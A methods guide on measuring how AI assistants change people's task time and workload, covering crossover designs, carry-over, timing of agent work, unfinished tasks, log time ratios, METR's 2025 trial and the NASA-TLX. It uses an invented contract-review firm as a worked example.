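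Students may also use an assistant differently because they are trying to learn. In the SQL study, the five undergraduates used the model's code in 35.7% of their attempts with it, compared with 73.3% for the six professionals. Some undergraduates told the model not to give them the answer, and one said that instructors had advised students to use such models to explain concepts. Professionals with a deadline have less reason to limit their use in this way. Students may also be worse at spotting the model's mistakes. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) cites evidence that novice programmers judge AI output less well than professionals, though most of that evidence comes from separate studies of each group.

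Participants' working conditions matter as much as their skill. The court staff whom Worledge and colleagues wanted to help spend an average of four minutes on a case. The law students in the experiment had more time and resources, which the researchers say makes it a conservative test of the assistant's benefits. That is plausible for accuracy, since unhurried students probably make fewer mistakes for the assistant to correct. It is less clear for time savings, because such rushed staff may be skipping the searches on which the assistant saves the most time.

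The hypothetical firm could use law students to learn how its new trainees would perform with the assistant, but it should not use them to predict whether senior reviewers will notice when the assistant is wrong about an unusual clause.

### Whether experience changes the effect

Amin and colleagues had twelve people edit one photograph with controls that an AI had selected and set for them, and another with controls they selected themselves. Six participants rated themselves as intermediate and six as professional. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average workload ratings were:

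| Group and rating | Own controls | AI-selected controls | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate, raw TLX (average of all six ratings) | 3.17 | 2.36 | −0.81 |
| Professional, raw TLX | 2.47 | 2.44 | −0.03 |
| Intermediate, mental demand | 4.50 | 2.50 | −2.00 |
| Professional, mental demand | 2.33 | 2.83 | +0.50 |

Workload fell for the intermediate users and hardly changed for the professionals, but this does not establish that experience made the difference. When Amin and colleagues compared the two groups' changes in raw TLX directly, the p-value was 0.106, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. If the groups did not really differ, a difference at least this large would still occur about 11% of the time.

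Mental demand did pass that threshold, with a p-value of 0.027, but it was one of six ratings that Amin and colleagues compared. If experience had no effect on any of them and the ratings were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still be about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶). A simple correction multiplies the p-value by the number of ratings, which gives 0.16.

With six people in a group, one person lowering a rating by three points lowers the group's average by half a point. The professionals' average for mental demand also started at 2.33, so it could fall by at most 1.33 before reaching the bottom of the scale. The intermediate users' average could fall much further. Amin and colleagues rightly call the comparison exploratory, and a conclusive one would need far more people in each group.

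The firm should record reviewers' experience with AI separately from their experience in the job. It could then spread regular AI users evenly across the orders of conditions. It should also check that everyone has practised. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), researchers gave the AI group a short tutorial with a practice exercise, but only 77% completed it. Merali instead monitored participants' practice attempts. The firm could likewise monitor practice on its warm-up contract and report how long each reviewer practised, since the results will apply to people with about that much practice.

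### The order of conditions

A within-subjects design removes differences between people from the comparison. It also produces more data per person, as Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024) explain in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*. This can make the estimate much more precise. Suppose the invented reviewers' times have a standard deviation of 15 minutes, and each reviewer's two times have a correlation of 0.7, meaning that fast reviewers tend to be fast both times. With six reviewers in each condition, the standard error of the difference (how far the estimate typically falls from the true effect) is 15 × √(1/6 + 1/6), or about 8.7 minutes. If all twelve work in both conditions, it is 15 × √(2 × (1 − 0.7)/12), or about 3.4 minutes.

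The drawback of having every reviewer do both conditions is that she does one of them second, when she has had practice and may be tired. The firm therefore uses four sequences, which cross the two conditions with the two contracts. Amin and colleagues crossed their two photographs and two conditions in the same way.

The table shows what would happen if the assistant had no effect. Contract A takes 60 minutes and contract B takes 70 when reviewed first, and practice makes everyone 10% faster on the second review.

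| Reviewers | First review | Minutes | Second review | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A, with assistant | 60 | B, search tool only | 63 |
| 4–6 | B, with assistant | 70 | A, search tool only | 54 |
| 7–9 | A, search tool only | 60 | B, with assistant | 63 |
| 10–12 | B, search tool only | 70 | A, with assistant | 54 |

The average is 61.75 minutes in both conditions, so the study correctly finds no effect. Suppose instead that everyone uses the assistant second, with six reviewers in each of the last two sequences. The average is then 65 minutes without the assistant and 58.5 with it, a time ratio of 0.90, and the 10% gain from practice can't be distinguished from a 10% saving from the assistant.

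Varying the order alone would not be enough. If everyone reviewed contract A with the assistant and contract B without it, with half the participants starting on each contract, the average times would be 57 minutes with the assistant and 66.5 without it. The assistant would appear to reduce review time by 14% because contract A was easier.

Brandebusemeyer and colleagues used an incomplete version of this design, in which nobody worked with Copilot first and then without it. Half the participants worked without Copilot in the first session and with it in the second, and the other half had it in both. Comparing the two sessions of the group that always had Copilot could show how much people improve with practice. The researchers found no significant difference in task time between the sessions and analysed them together, but with so few people, they could easily have missed a practice gain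 of 10%.

Task order can matter in a between-subjects study too. In Stewart and colleagues' study, all participants did the three design tasks in the same order. The AI tool's effect differed between tasks, but this could partly reflect how much practice participants had with the tool before each one.

### Carry-over that counterbalancing cannot remove

Counterbalancing works when the first review changes the second by the same amount in either order. This may not be true with an assistant, because reviewers who use it first may learn from it what to look for, or get used to its help and make less effort without it. Neither effect occurs in reviewers who start with the search tool.

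*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that people can do worse after losing an assistant. In the second experiment, paid online participants solved fraction problems, some with an AI model that could give them the answers. The researchers then removed the model without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for people who had never had it. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so professionals doing their own job might try harder.

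Carry-over can also affect workload ratings. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had previously had AI help did not reliably do better when working alone than people who had never had it, but they rated their own success higher on the NASA-TLX.

Carry-over can bias a counterbalanced study even without a practice effect. For example, an assistant might cut a review from 60 minutes to 50. If reviewers who lose the assistant after the first review are slower than usual and take 66 minutes, the average with the assistant is still 50, but the baseline average is 63, halfway between 60 and 66. The measured saving is then 13 minutes instead of 10. If those reviewers had instead learned something useful from the assistant and taken 54 minutes, the baseline average would be 57 and the measured saving 7. In both cases the error is half the carry-over,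 and adding more reviewers does not reduce it.

In drug trials, researchers often leave a gap between treatments so that the first drug can clear the body. Frattini and colleagues point out that this rarely works for tools and techniques, because people would have to unlearn what they have learned. The firm could instead compare only the first reviews, which no earlier condition has affected. In the example, this gives the correct saving of 10 minutes, but it leaves six reviewers in each condition and loses the precision of the within-subjects design. If the firm expects strong carry-over, it should plan a larger between-subjects study from the start.

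Researchers seldom account for carry-over between conditions. Frattini and colleagues reviewed 67 software-engineering experiments in which participants worked in every condition, and only about 3% included carry-over in the statistical analysis. All 67 came from papers that cited guidelines on this subject, so the proportion in other papers is probably no higher.

### What to fix in advance

A study with several outcomes and possible exclusions gives researchers many chances to find a favourable result. Preregistration limits this by requiring them to record their plan in a public registry before they collect data, so readers can compare the plan with what the researchers later report.

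*Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment on software development, is a useful model. It used a preregistered, two-phase design to test whether code written with an AI assistant is easier or harder for developers to change by hand later. It measured completion time, perceived productivity, code quality (using a score called CodeHealth) and test coverage, the share of the code that automated tests run. Participants could keep to their preferred way of working, which made it less likely that people told to avoid AI would use it anyway. However, developers who prefer AI may differ from those who do not, and preregistration does not correct for that.

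Researchers should base exclusions on information from before the conditions begin to differ. In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues removed people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. People with AI could meet the second requirement by copying its answers. The researchers therefore excluded only 3% of the AI group but 26% of the comparison group, probably including many of its weakest members. Afterwards, the AI group solved 57% of the problems without help, compared with 74% for the comparison group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test that everyone took before the AI was available. This removed about 12% of one group and 13% of the other, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. Some other details had changed too, but the first rule probably exaggerated the effect.

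The assistant can change during a study. In the SQL study, participants used ChatGPT's default model, which changed from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 for the last three of the 16 participants. An assistant can also be out of date by the time the results appear. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), clinical research coordinators corrected information that GPT-4o-mini had extracted from trial documents. The paper's best system used the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the coordinators' times do not measure how long they would need with that system.

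The invented firm's plan could be short:

- The main outcome is the time ratio. The firm also reports the quality score, whatever the time ratio turns out to be.
- The firm excludes a reviewer only if the software fails or she has seen one of the contracts before, and recruits a replacement for the same sequence.
- All reviewers use one named model version with the same instructions, settings and search access. If the supplier withdraws that version, the firm pauses the study and reports the change.
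- The analysis compares each reviewer's two times, allows for order and contract, and includes reviewers who never opened the assistant. Any comparison between junior and senior reviewers is exploratory.

The firm can still change the plan if something unexpected happens, provided it reports what it changed, when and why.

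## Measuring task time

The invented firm's main outcome is the time ratio, so it has to decide before the first session what counts as time spent on a review. If the clock stopped when the assistant gave its answer, a reviewer who then spent 20 minutes checking that answer would look 20 minutes faster than she was.

### Starting and stopping the clock

In the invented study, the clock starts when a reviewer opens the contract and stops when she says she has finished. Everything she does for the review in between counts, including reading the contract, writing requests, waiting for replies, checking them and fixing mistakes. Waiting counts because the reviewer can't finish without it, even though faster software would shorten it. Consent, training and questionnaires do not count. The same rule applies in both conditions, so waiting for the search tool counts too.

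Studies need a separate rule for time lost to faults in the assistant. In the Figma experiment, the AI tool sometimes failed to produce an editable design until the participant prompted it again, and Stewart and colleagues counted the time this took. They note that their result may therefore understate what such tools can do. Counting it was still right for a study of that version of the product, because its users would have had the same trouble.

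Some of the work on a task may come after the participant submits the result. In METR's early-2025 trial, Becker and colleagues asked developers to record their active time on each task before another developer reviewed the code and, separately, their active time on changes after the review. The time after review averaged 9 minutes without AI and 15 minutes with it. That difference could be due to chance, but timing only up to the first submission would have missed it. An employer whose senior lawyers correct the reviewers' work should time those corrections as well.

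Interruptions are a bigger problem when people work unsupervised. In *Echoes of AI*, 73 of 151 participants said they had not done the task in one uninterrupted session, so their recorded times included breaks. The researchers obtained 67 estimates of working time from participants and used these instead of the recorded times. They also excluded 11 times that exceeded 16 hours. Using estimates was probably the best correction available, but it made many of the times depend on participants' memory. A pause button would have avoided some of these problems. Researchers who expect very long times should decide how to treat them before seeing which condition each time came from.

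### Dividing up the assisted time

Total task time does not show why an assistant saved time or failed to. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) tested AI-generated links between a document's text and figures. People with the links gave better answers but took about as long as people without them. The paper suggests that they found details faster but then spent extra time double-checking. This is plausible, but total times cannot confirm it.

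Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, divided the time people spent on short tasks with a chatbot into three parts:

assisted time = prompting + model response + reading and processing the response

The average task took 86.2 seconds with the chatbot, with 48.7 seconds spent on prompting and 37.6 on processing the response. These two figures account for the whole time, so one of them presumably includes the wait for the model. Prompting took longer even though people copied 41% of the prompts straight from the instructions. A quicker way to give the chatbot the task would therefore have helped more than a faster model.

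In a contract review, the firm would need a fourth category for work that does not involve the assistant, such as reading the contract itself. The assistant's log records when a reviewer sent a request and when the reply arrived, but not whether she spent the next four minutes checking the reply or reading the next clause, so somebody has to watch the screen recording. Becker and colleagues had people label what developers were doing in 143 hours of recordings, to within about ten seconds. In the 44 usable recordings of tasks with AI allowed, developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for the AI and 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output. The labellers began with the shorter recordings to get through more of them, so these percentages may differ on long tasks.

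### Agents that work in the background

Elapsed time, which matters for deadlines, runs from the start of a task to its end. Attended time, which matters for labour costs, includes only the minutes a person spends working on the task. The two are nearly the same when a chatbot answers within seconds. But an agent may run for twenty minutes while its user does something else, and only elapsed time includes those minutes.

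*NeuDiff Agent* (2026) describes a system that helps scientists work out crystal structures from neutron measurements. From the first request to the final file, the system took an average of 86.5 minutes with one model and 94.4 with another, compared with 435 minutes for a manual reference run. The researchers divided these times into user time and machine time, which is good practice. Each average comes from five controlled replays, so the small spread in times reflects how consistently the system ran, not how much scientists differ.

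The two measures differ more when several agents run at once. Suppose a later version of the invented firm's assistant reviews contracts by itself. For each contract, a reviewer spends 5 minutes instructing it, it runs for 20 minutes, and she spends 15 minutes checking its work. Without the assistant, she needs 35 minutes per contract. She instructs three agents one after another, has 10 minutes free until the first one finishes, and then checks the three results in turn.

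| Way of timing three contracts | With agents | Without | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of each contract's elapsed time | 40 + 50 + 60 = 150 minutes | 105 minutes | 1.43 |
| Elapsed time for the whole batch | 70 minutes | 105 minutes | 0.67 |
| Attended time | 60 minutes | 105 minutes | 0.57 |

The first row makes the agents look slow because it counts the same minutes up to three times. The firm should report the other two rows. It should also ask what she did in the ten free minutes, since they were of little use if she spent them waiting for the agents to finish.

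*ParallelPilot* (2026) tested a tool for programmers who run several coding agents in parallel, and split the time for each task at the point where the programmer first launched an agent. A task took an average of 12.4 minutes with the tool and 15.9 without it, but these averages include only people who completed all 12 tasks in both conditions. In both conditions, about a quarter of the time came before the launch. The time after the launch includes both the agent's running time and the programmer's monitoring, so how long programmers spent attending to each task is unknown.

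Asking people to subtract the minutes when they were not attending to a task does not work well. In its late-2025 experiment, METR (2026) found the reported hours unreliable for developers who used several agents at once. Recording which window is active gives a better estimate, although a person can look at one window while thinking about another task.

### Time limits and unfinished tasks

Researchers often set a time limit so that sessions fit a schedule. If some people run out of time, averaging only the finished tasks can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose four people would need 20, 32, 36 and 40 minutes without an assistant, and the limit is 30 minutes. Only the first finishes, so the average is 20 minutes. With an assistant that cuts every time by 20%, they would need 16, 25.6, 28.8 and 32 minutes. Three finish, and their average is 23.5 minutes. The assistant appears to slow people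 down by 17% because it helped two slower people finish, which added their times to the average.

Stewart and colleagues warn that their 20% time saving has this problem. It covers only completed tasks, and the AI tool also changed people's chances of completing a task, particularly for product managers on the third task.

Sometimes nobody in one condition finishes the task. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 76 people with programming experience 25 minutes for a task in either Python or Java. 62 could use any AI assistant, and the other 14 could use none. Everyone completed the first step, and the table shows how many completed the later steps.

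| Step | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Python, step 2 | 27 of 31 | 4 of 8 |
| Python, step 3 (last) | 22 of 31 | 0 of 8 |
| Java, step 2 | 25 of 31 | 2 of 6 |
| Java, step 3 | 13 of 31 | 0 of 6 |
| Java, step 4 (last) | 10 of 31 | 0 of 6 |
| Either task, every step correct | 10 of 62 | 0 of 14 |

People without AI have no average finishing time, but completion rates can still be compared. Across both tasks, 32 of the 62 people with AI completed the last step, compared with none of the 14 without it. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap in fully correct work could more easily be due to chance. Ten of the 62 people with AI got everything right, and if people without AI had the same chance of doing so, all 14 would still fail about 9% of the time.

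We can't tell how much of the gap is due to AI, because Wu and colleagues did not assign people to groups at random. They put those who had never or rarely used AI for programming in the group without it, and these people may have differed in other ways, such as general programming skill. They also excluded four people who did not complete the tasks in class, which is a mistake when completion is an outcome. But the exclusion can't explain the gap, because even if all four had been in the AI group, 32 of its 66 members would have completed the last step.

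The time limit was based on a pilot in which eight people showed that the core of each task was feasible in 25 minutes. In the main study, only 13% of participants got everything right. A firm that wants to compare times should set a limit that nearly everyone in its pilot meets without the assistant.

Another common approach is to record every unfinished task as taking the full time limit. In *MUSE*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave 15 people 30 minutes for each of two data-analysis tasks, which they did by directing an AI agent. Five people used MUSE, an interface for following and correcting the agent. Five saw the agent's raw logs, and five used an interface modelled on DiLLS, an earlier system that summarises the logs. The paper lists the time for every task, with all seven failures recorded as exactly 30 minutes, so readers can recalculate the averages in different ways.

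| Interface | Tasks completed | Mean with failures as 30 minutes | Mean of completed tasks | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | 5 of 10 | 26.2 | 22.4 | At least 28 |
| DiLLS | 9 of 10 | 18.6 | 17.3 | 18.5 |
| MUSE | 9 of 10 | 17.0 | 15.6 | 16 |

Chen and colleagues report that people took 35% less time with MUSE than with raw logs, a figure calculated from the first column of means. Counting only completed tasks gives 31%. If each failed task would have taken 45 minutes, the saving would be 45%. The 35% correctly measures how much less of the half hour people used, but it probably understates the saving in the time needed to finish. The median avoids this problem when more than half of the tasks are finished, because it doesn't depend on how long the slowest ones would have taken. With five people per interface and a different mix of tasks for each, none of these figures is a precise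 estimate of MUSE's benefit.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, uses all the tasks without inventing times for the unfinished ones. It treats an unfinished task as taking some unknown time over 30 minutes. The simplest version plots the share of tasks still unfinished over time. After 20 minutes, that share was 9 of 10 with raw logs, 5 of 10 with DiLLS and 3 of 10 with MUSE. A regression version, the accelerated failure time model, estimates a time ratio from both finished and unfinished tasks.

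These methods assume that people whose timing stops early would otherwise have continued like those still working. This is reasonable when a time limit stops everyone at the same point, but not when people give up, since they are probably the ones who were struggling. *Just Like This* (2026), in which 12 people did three short tasks in each of three conditions, therefore counted giving up separately from running out of time. Participants decided when a task was complete, so the study's completion counts do not show how many results were correct.

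### Time ratios and logarithms

The invented firm allowed two hours per contract, and all twelve reviewers finished both reviews. These are their invented times in minutes:

| Reviewer | Search tool | Assistant | Time ratio | Logarithm of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | −0.288 |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| 3 | 80 | 48 | 0.60 | −0.511 |
| 4 | 45 | 54 | 1.20 | 0.182 |
| 5 | 70 | 49 | 0.70 | −0.357 |
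| 6 | 55 | 55 | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| 7 | 90 | 63 | 0.70 | −0.357 |
| 8 | 40 | 44 | 1.10 | 0.095 |
| 9 | 65 | 52 | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| 10 | 75 | 60 | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| 11 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | −0.105 |
| 12 | 60 | 78 | 1.30 | 0.262 |
| Mean | 61.7 | 52.8 | | −0.146 |

The means differ by 8.9 minutes, which is easy to understand, but minutes are an awkward unit for analysing task times. Times are usually skewed because they cannot fall below zero, while a few people take very long and can dominate the average. An assistant is also more likely to save the same percentage of time on every contract than the same number of minutes.

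Averaging the ratios directly does not work either. If one reviewer takes half as long with the assistant and another takes twice as long, the effects should cancel out, but the average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25. Averaging their natural logarithms, −0.693 and 0.693, gives zero, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.

The firm therefore averages the logarithms and converts the result back. The mean of −0.146 gives a time ratio of e^−0.146, or 0.865. This is the geometric mean of the twelve ratios, and it means that a review typically took 13.5% less time with the assistant. For the confidence interval, the firm needs the standard deviation of the twelve logarithms, which is 0.237:

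standard error = 0.237 ÷ √12 = 0.068

interval for the mean logarithm = −0.146 ± 2.20 × 0.068 = −0.296 to 0.005

interval for the time ratio = e^−0.296 to e^0.005 = 0.74 to 1.005

The multiplier 2.20 comes from the t distribution for twelve pairs. The p-value is about 0.056, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The firm also planned to adjust for order and contract. This adjustment leaves the ratio at 0.865, because the design is balanced, but widens the interval slightly, to between 0.73 and 1.02.

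Using logarithms also reduces the effect of a single unusual time. If reviewer 12 had taken a long phone call and the clock had recorded 178 minutes instead of 78, the mean time with the assistant would have risen to 61.1 minutes, removing almost all of the saving. The geometric mean ratio would have risen only to 0.93. The firm should still correct the error if it can.

A finance manager may care more about total hours than about the typical reviewer. The ratio of the two means (0.855) is then more useful, because it gives more weight to long reviews, which cost more. The firm can report both measures if it chose its main one in advance.

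The firm's best estimate is a time saving of 13.5%, but the data are compatible with anything from a 26% saving to a very slight loss. Twelve reviewers are too few to establish whether the assistant saves time. It would be wrong to announce either that it does or, because the p-value is above 0.05, that it has no effect. A p-value of 0.056 is practically the same evidence as one of 0.049.

Three of the twelve reviewers were slower with the assistant. This does not prove that it suits some reviewers and hinders others, because each did only one review per condition, and anyone can have a slow day. Reviewer 12's recording might show whether she spent her extra 18 minutes checking. The firm would have to time her on several more contracts to find out whether she is reliably slower with the assistant.

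### METR's early-2025 trial

METR's trial with experienced open-source developers is the best-known case of a measured time contradicting what people believed. In the trial, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly allowed AI on 136 of the tasks and prohibited it on the other 110. When AI was allowed, the developers mainly used the code editor Cursor and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

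Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI. METR's later update gives an interval of 2% to 39% for this increase. Before each task, the developers had forecast that AI would reduce its time, by 24% on average. After the study, they estimated that AI had reduced their times by 20%. Economics experts had expected a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts had expected 38%.

Becker and colleagues used logarithms too, but they could not pair each person's times on matched tasks, because every task was different. They fitted this equation instead:

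log(time) = a + b × (1 if AI was allowed, 0 if not) + c × log(developer's forecast without AI) + error

The time ratio is e^b, or 1.19, which means a slowdown of 19%. This estimate uses the developers' forecasts to adjust for task difficulty. The tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder: developers forecast that they would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Without this adjustment, comparing the average times would have given a slowdown of 34%. The adjustment is fair because developers made the forecasts before they knew which condition each task would fall into.

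Earlier trials had mostly found that AI saved time. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that three AI features shortened it by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. This is compatible with the slowdown METR found, since METR's developers worked on code they knew very well. AI slowed them more on the kinds of tasks they had done before, and several said it lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. METR warns against extending its result to other developers or to unfamiliar code.

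Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, which is a fair objection to the result. But those who had were slowed down about as much, and excluding each developer's first few tasks with AI did not change the result much. There is too little data on very experienced users to tell whether long experience removes the slowdown. One developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor use was faster with AI. A second later said that he also had more than 50 hours, and adding his tasks reduced the group's estimated speed-up from about 25% to about zero.

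Other objections concern the way the trial ran:

- Developers could have ignored the rules. Recordings showed AI use in 3 of 54 tasks where METR had ruled it out, and no AI use in 16% of those where METR had allowed it. Neither is common enough to turn a real saving into a slowdown.
- Some tasks remained unfinished. Developers failed to complete 13 assigned tasks, seven with AI ruled out and six with AI allowed. Among developers who left none undone, the slowdown was 21%.
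- People may do more when they have AI. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with AI allowed, a difference that could be due to chance. More code isn't necessarily more useful work, but this objection remains open.
- Sixteen developers are a small sample. A calculation that also treats the developers as a random sample gives a somewhat wider interval, which matters when the lower end is only 2%.

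The trial's times also came from the developers themselves. Where screen recordings were available, their length gave a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the reported times for the same tasks. The developers could report reasonably accurately how long a task had just taken, but they misjudged how long it would have taken if done another way, which is much harder to estimate.

The most important objection in late 2026 is that the trial tested tools that are now almost two years old. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025, though its late-2025 experiment could not show by how much. The 19% figure should not appear in a current business case. The gap between developers' beliefs and the measured times does not depend on the tools in the same way, but it needs support from other studies.

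### Expected and remembered savings

Yu and colleagues provide some of that support, with different people and much simpler work. Their three preregistered studies had 2,691 participants. The tasks took less than five minutes and included adding numbers, finding a spelling mistake and writing a thank-you note. In the second study, 600 people predicted how long such tasks would take with and without AI. The researchers randomly assigned another 1,001 people to do the tasks alone or with a chatbot that used GPT-4o.

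| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted seconds | 99.0 | 43.3 | 55.7 |
| Measured seconds | 93.7 | 86.2 | 7.5 |

People predicted their unaided times well. Almost all of their error came from expecting AI to be twice as fast as it was. The 7.5 seconds saved with AI could be due to chance, and on the easier half of the tasks, people were 10 seconds slower with AI.

The two samples overlapped by only 307 people, so the comparison shows that people on average overestimate the time saved, but not how wrong any one person was. Participants in the AI group also had to use the chatbot at least once per task, even to add 27 and 56, and few professionals would use a chatbot for that at work. The results also don't apply to an hour-long contract review, where writing a request takes up a much smaller share of the time.

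The evidence so far suggests that people don't correct these predictions after using AI. The developers in METR's study lowered their estimate only from 24% to 20% over weeks of work. In Yu and colleagues' third study, people who had just done two tasks with AI were slightly less inclined than others to agree that working alone was faster on the easy tasks that followed, but the researchers measured this within a single session.

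Survey results therefore call for caution. In METR's 2026 survey, the median answer was that AI made people three times as fast, a time ratio of 0.33. METR notes that people may answer with their current tasks in mind instead of the ones they would have done without AI. As in the example of the engineer with two task lists, this raises the reported speedup even if everyone judges their times accurately.

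Reported time savings also seem unrelated to reported changes in output. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports a survey in which the correlation between the two was 0.008, or practically zero. The savings could still be real if people used the time to rest or to do the same work more carefully. But an employer can't assume that time savings reported in a survey will lead to more finished work.

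There is no basis yet for correcting self-reports by a standard amount, such as the 40-percentage-point error in METR's trial. METR knew of no study but its own that had both asked people to estimate the effect and measured it in an experiment with the same people. The error may well differ between tasks and tools.

The invented firm can ask its reviewers how much time they think the assistant saved them, because people who believe it helps will probably keep using it. It should ask after both reviews, before anyone has seen the measured times, and report the answers separately from those times. If the firm can't time tasks automatically, it should ask reviewers to note when they start, pause and stop, and then calculate the saving itself.

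## Measuring workload with the NASA-TLX

Task times do not measure how demanding a review felt, so the invented reviewers also fill in the NASA-TLX after each one. The score is simple to calculate, but misreading an item or switching from paper to screen can shift it by several points.

### How NASA built the index

Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, define workload as the burden on a person of reaching a given level of performance. Workload therefore depends on the person as well as the task. The same contract can be a heavier load for a trainee than for a senior reviewer.

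The research began with a survey that asked people in many occupations which of 19 factors they considered equivalent to workload. At least 14 of the factors were each chosen by more than 60% of respondents. In later experiments, people rated nine factors and their overall workload after laboratory tasks and flight simulations. Sixteen of these experiments provided 3,461 sets of ratings from 247 people.

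Hart and Staveland wanted no more than six items, so that people could answer during real operations. They dropped fatigue because it had little connection with overall workload, and stress because it overlapped with frustration. They split task difficulty into mental and physical demand, and merged mental and physical effort into one item, a decision they call arbitrary. The six items are a practical selection from the data, and another team could reasonably have chosen a slightly different set.

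In a validation study, six men did 13 kinds of task, including mental arithmetic and tracking a moving target. Their ratings on the six items accounted for 78% to 90% of the variation in their ratings of overall workload, depending on the type of task. The items therefore cover most of what these men meant by workload. But the same men gave both sets of ratings, so the agreement does not show that either set matches anything outside their own judgement.

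### The six items

| Item | What it asks | Score of 0 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task required | Low | High |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity the task required | Low | High |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure the person felt from the pace of the task | Low | High |
| Performance | How successful the person thinks she was, and how satisfied she is with that | Good | Poor |
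| Effort | How hard she had to work, mentally and physically, to perform as she did | Low | High |
| Frustration | How insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed she felt | Low | High |

In the usual version, each item is a line with 21 positions, which researchers score from 0 to 100 in steps of five.

Mental demand concerns the task, while effort concerns what the person put into it. A reviewer may find a contract very demanding and still make little effort, for example by accepting whatever the assistant suggests. Hart and Staveland point out that people often reduce their workload by lowering their standards or leaving part of a task undone. A low workload score is therefore a good result only if the quality of the work does not drop.

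### Weighted and raw scores

The original method gives more weight to the items that mattered most to the person. For each of the 15 possible pairs of items, the person chooses the one that contributed more to their workload. An item's weight is the number of times they chose it, from 0 to 5.

These are one invented reviewer's answers after a review:

| Item | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
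| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 55 | 3 | 165 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 65 | 4 | 260 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | 270 | 15 | 875 |

raw TLX = 270 ÷ 6 = 45

weighted TLX = 875 ÷ 15 = 58.3

The weighted score is higher because she gave the most weight to the items she rated highest, and none to physical demand. This probably happens often in office work. In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025), people read a chart and then filled in one of several versions of the questionnaire. The seven people who did the full paired comparisons averaged 65.3 with weights and 51.8 without them. Anyone who compared a weighted score from one study with a raw score from another could mistake a gap like this for a difference in workload.

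Pahr and Di Bartolomeo still favour the weights, because they show which parts of the workload mattered to each person. Participants took a median of 156 seconds to complete the weighted questionnaire, compared with 81 for the raw version, and found it more frustrating. Only 20 people finished the study, so these figures are rough.

There is little evidence that the weights improve the total. Hart's 2006 review, *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, describes 29 studies that compared the weighted and raw scores. The raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, and she concludes that researchers can use either. The method also limits the weights. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* that a person who chooses consistently has to give the items weights from 5 down to 0. The lowest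 item then drops out of the score, and the highest can never count for more than a third of it, even if it caused nearly all of the workload.

It is also unclear when to collect the weights. Hart and Staveland recommended asking about the kind of task the person had just done, because weights based on people's general ideas of workload had barely improved the scores' sensitivity. Hart's later review describes collecting them at the start of a study, based on each person's own definition of workload.

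Collecting separate weights for each review would also make it harder to compare conditions. Suppose the invented reviewer gives the same six ratings after her other review, but now ranks frustration first, followed by performance, mental demand, temporal demand, effort and physical demand. Her weighted score would fall from 58.3 to 47.0. The firm therefore uses the raw TLX.

### The reversed performance item

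A mark further to the right means more of the thing named on five of the items, but worse performance on the performance item. The invented reviewer thought she had done fairly well, so she correctly marked 30, towards the "good" end. If she had assumed that a high mark meant success, she would have marked 70. Her raw TLX would then have been 51.7 (310 ÷ 6) instead of 45, and her weighted score 63.7 instead of 58.3.

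Hart and Staveland considered reading the NASA-TLX questions aloud the least desirable method, partly because people might expect a high number to mean good performance, when it means poor performance. In the 2025 field study at SAP, some developers made this mistake with a written version and noticed only after several tasks. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues corrected the scores of developers who reported the mistake, but could not correct those of any who never noticed it.

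In *Tipping the Scales*, a dissertation on the questionnaire's design, Taylor (2026) also concludes that the reversed scale contributes to confusion and wrong answers. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo suspected the same when their participants' performance ratings varied widely.

In a within-subjects study, a reviewer might misread the item after her first review and get it right after her second. Her error would then count against whichever condition came first. Counterbalancing makes such errors roughly cancel out on average, but they may not cancel out with twelve reviewers, and they add noise either way.

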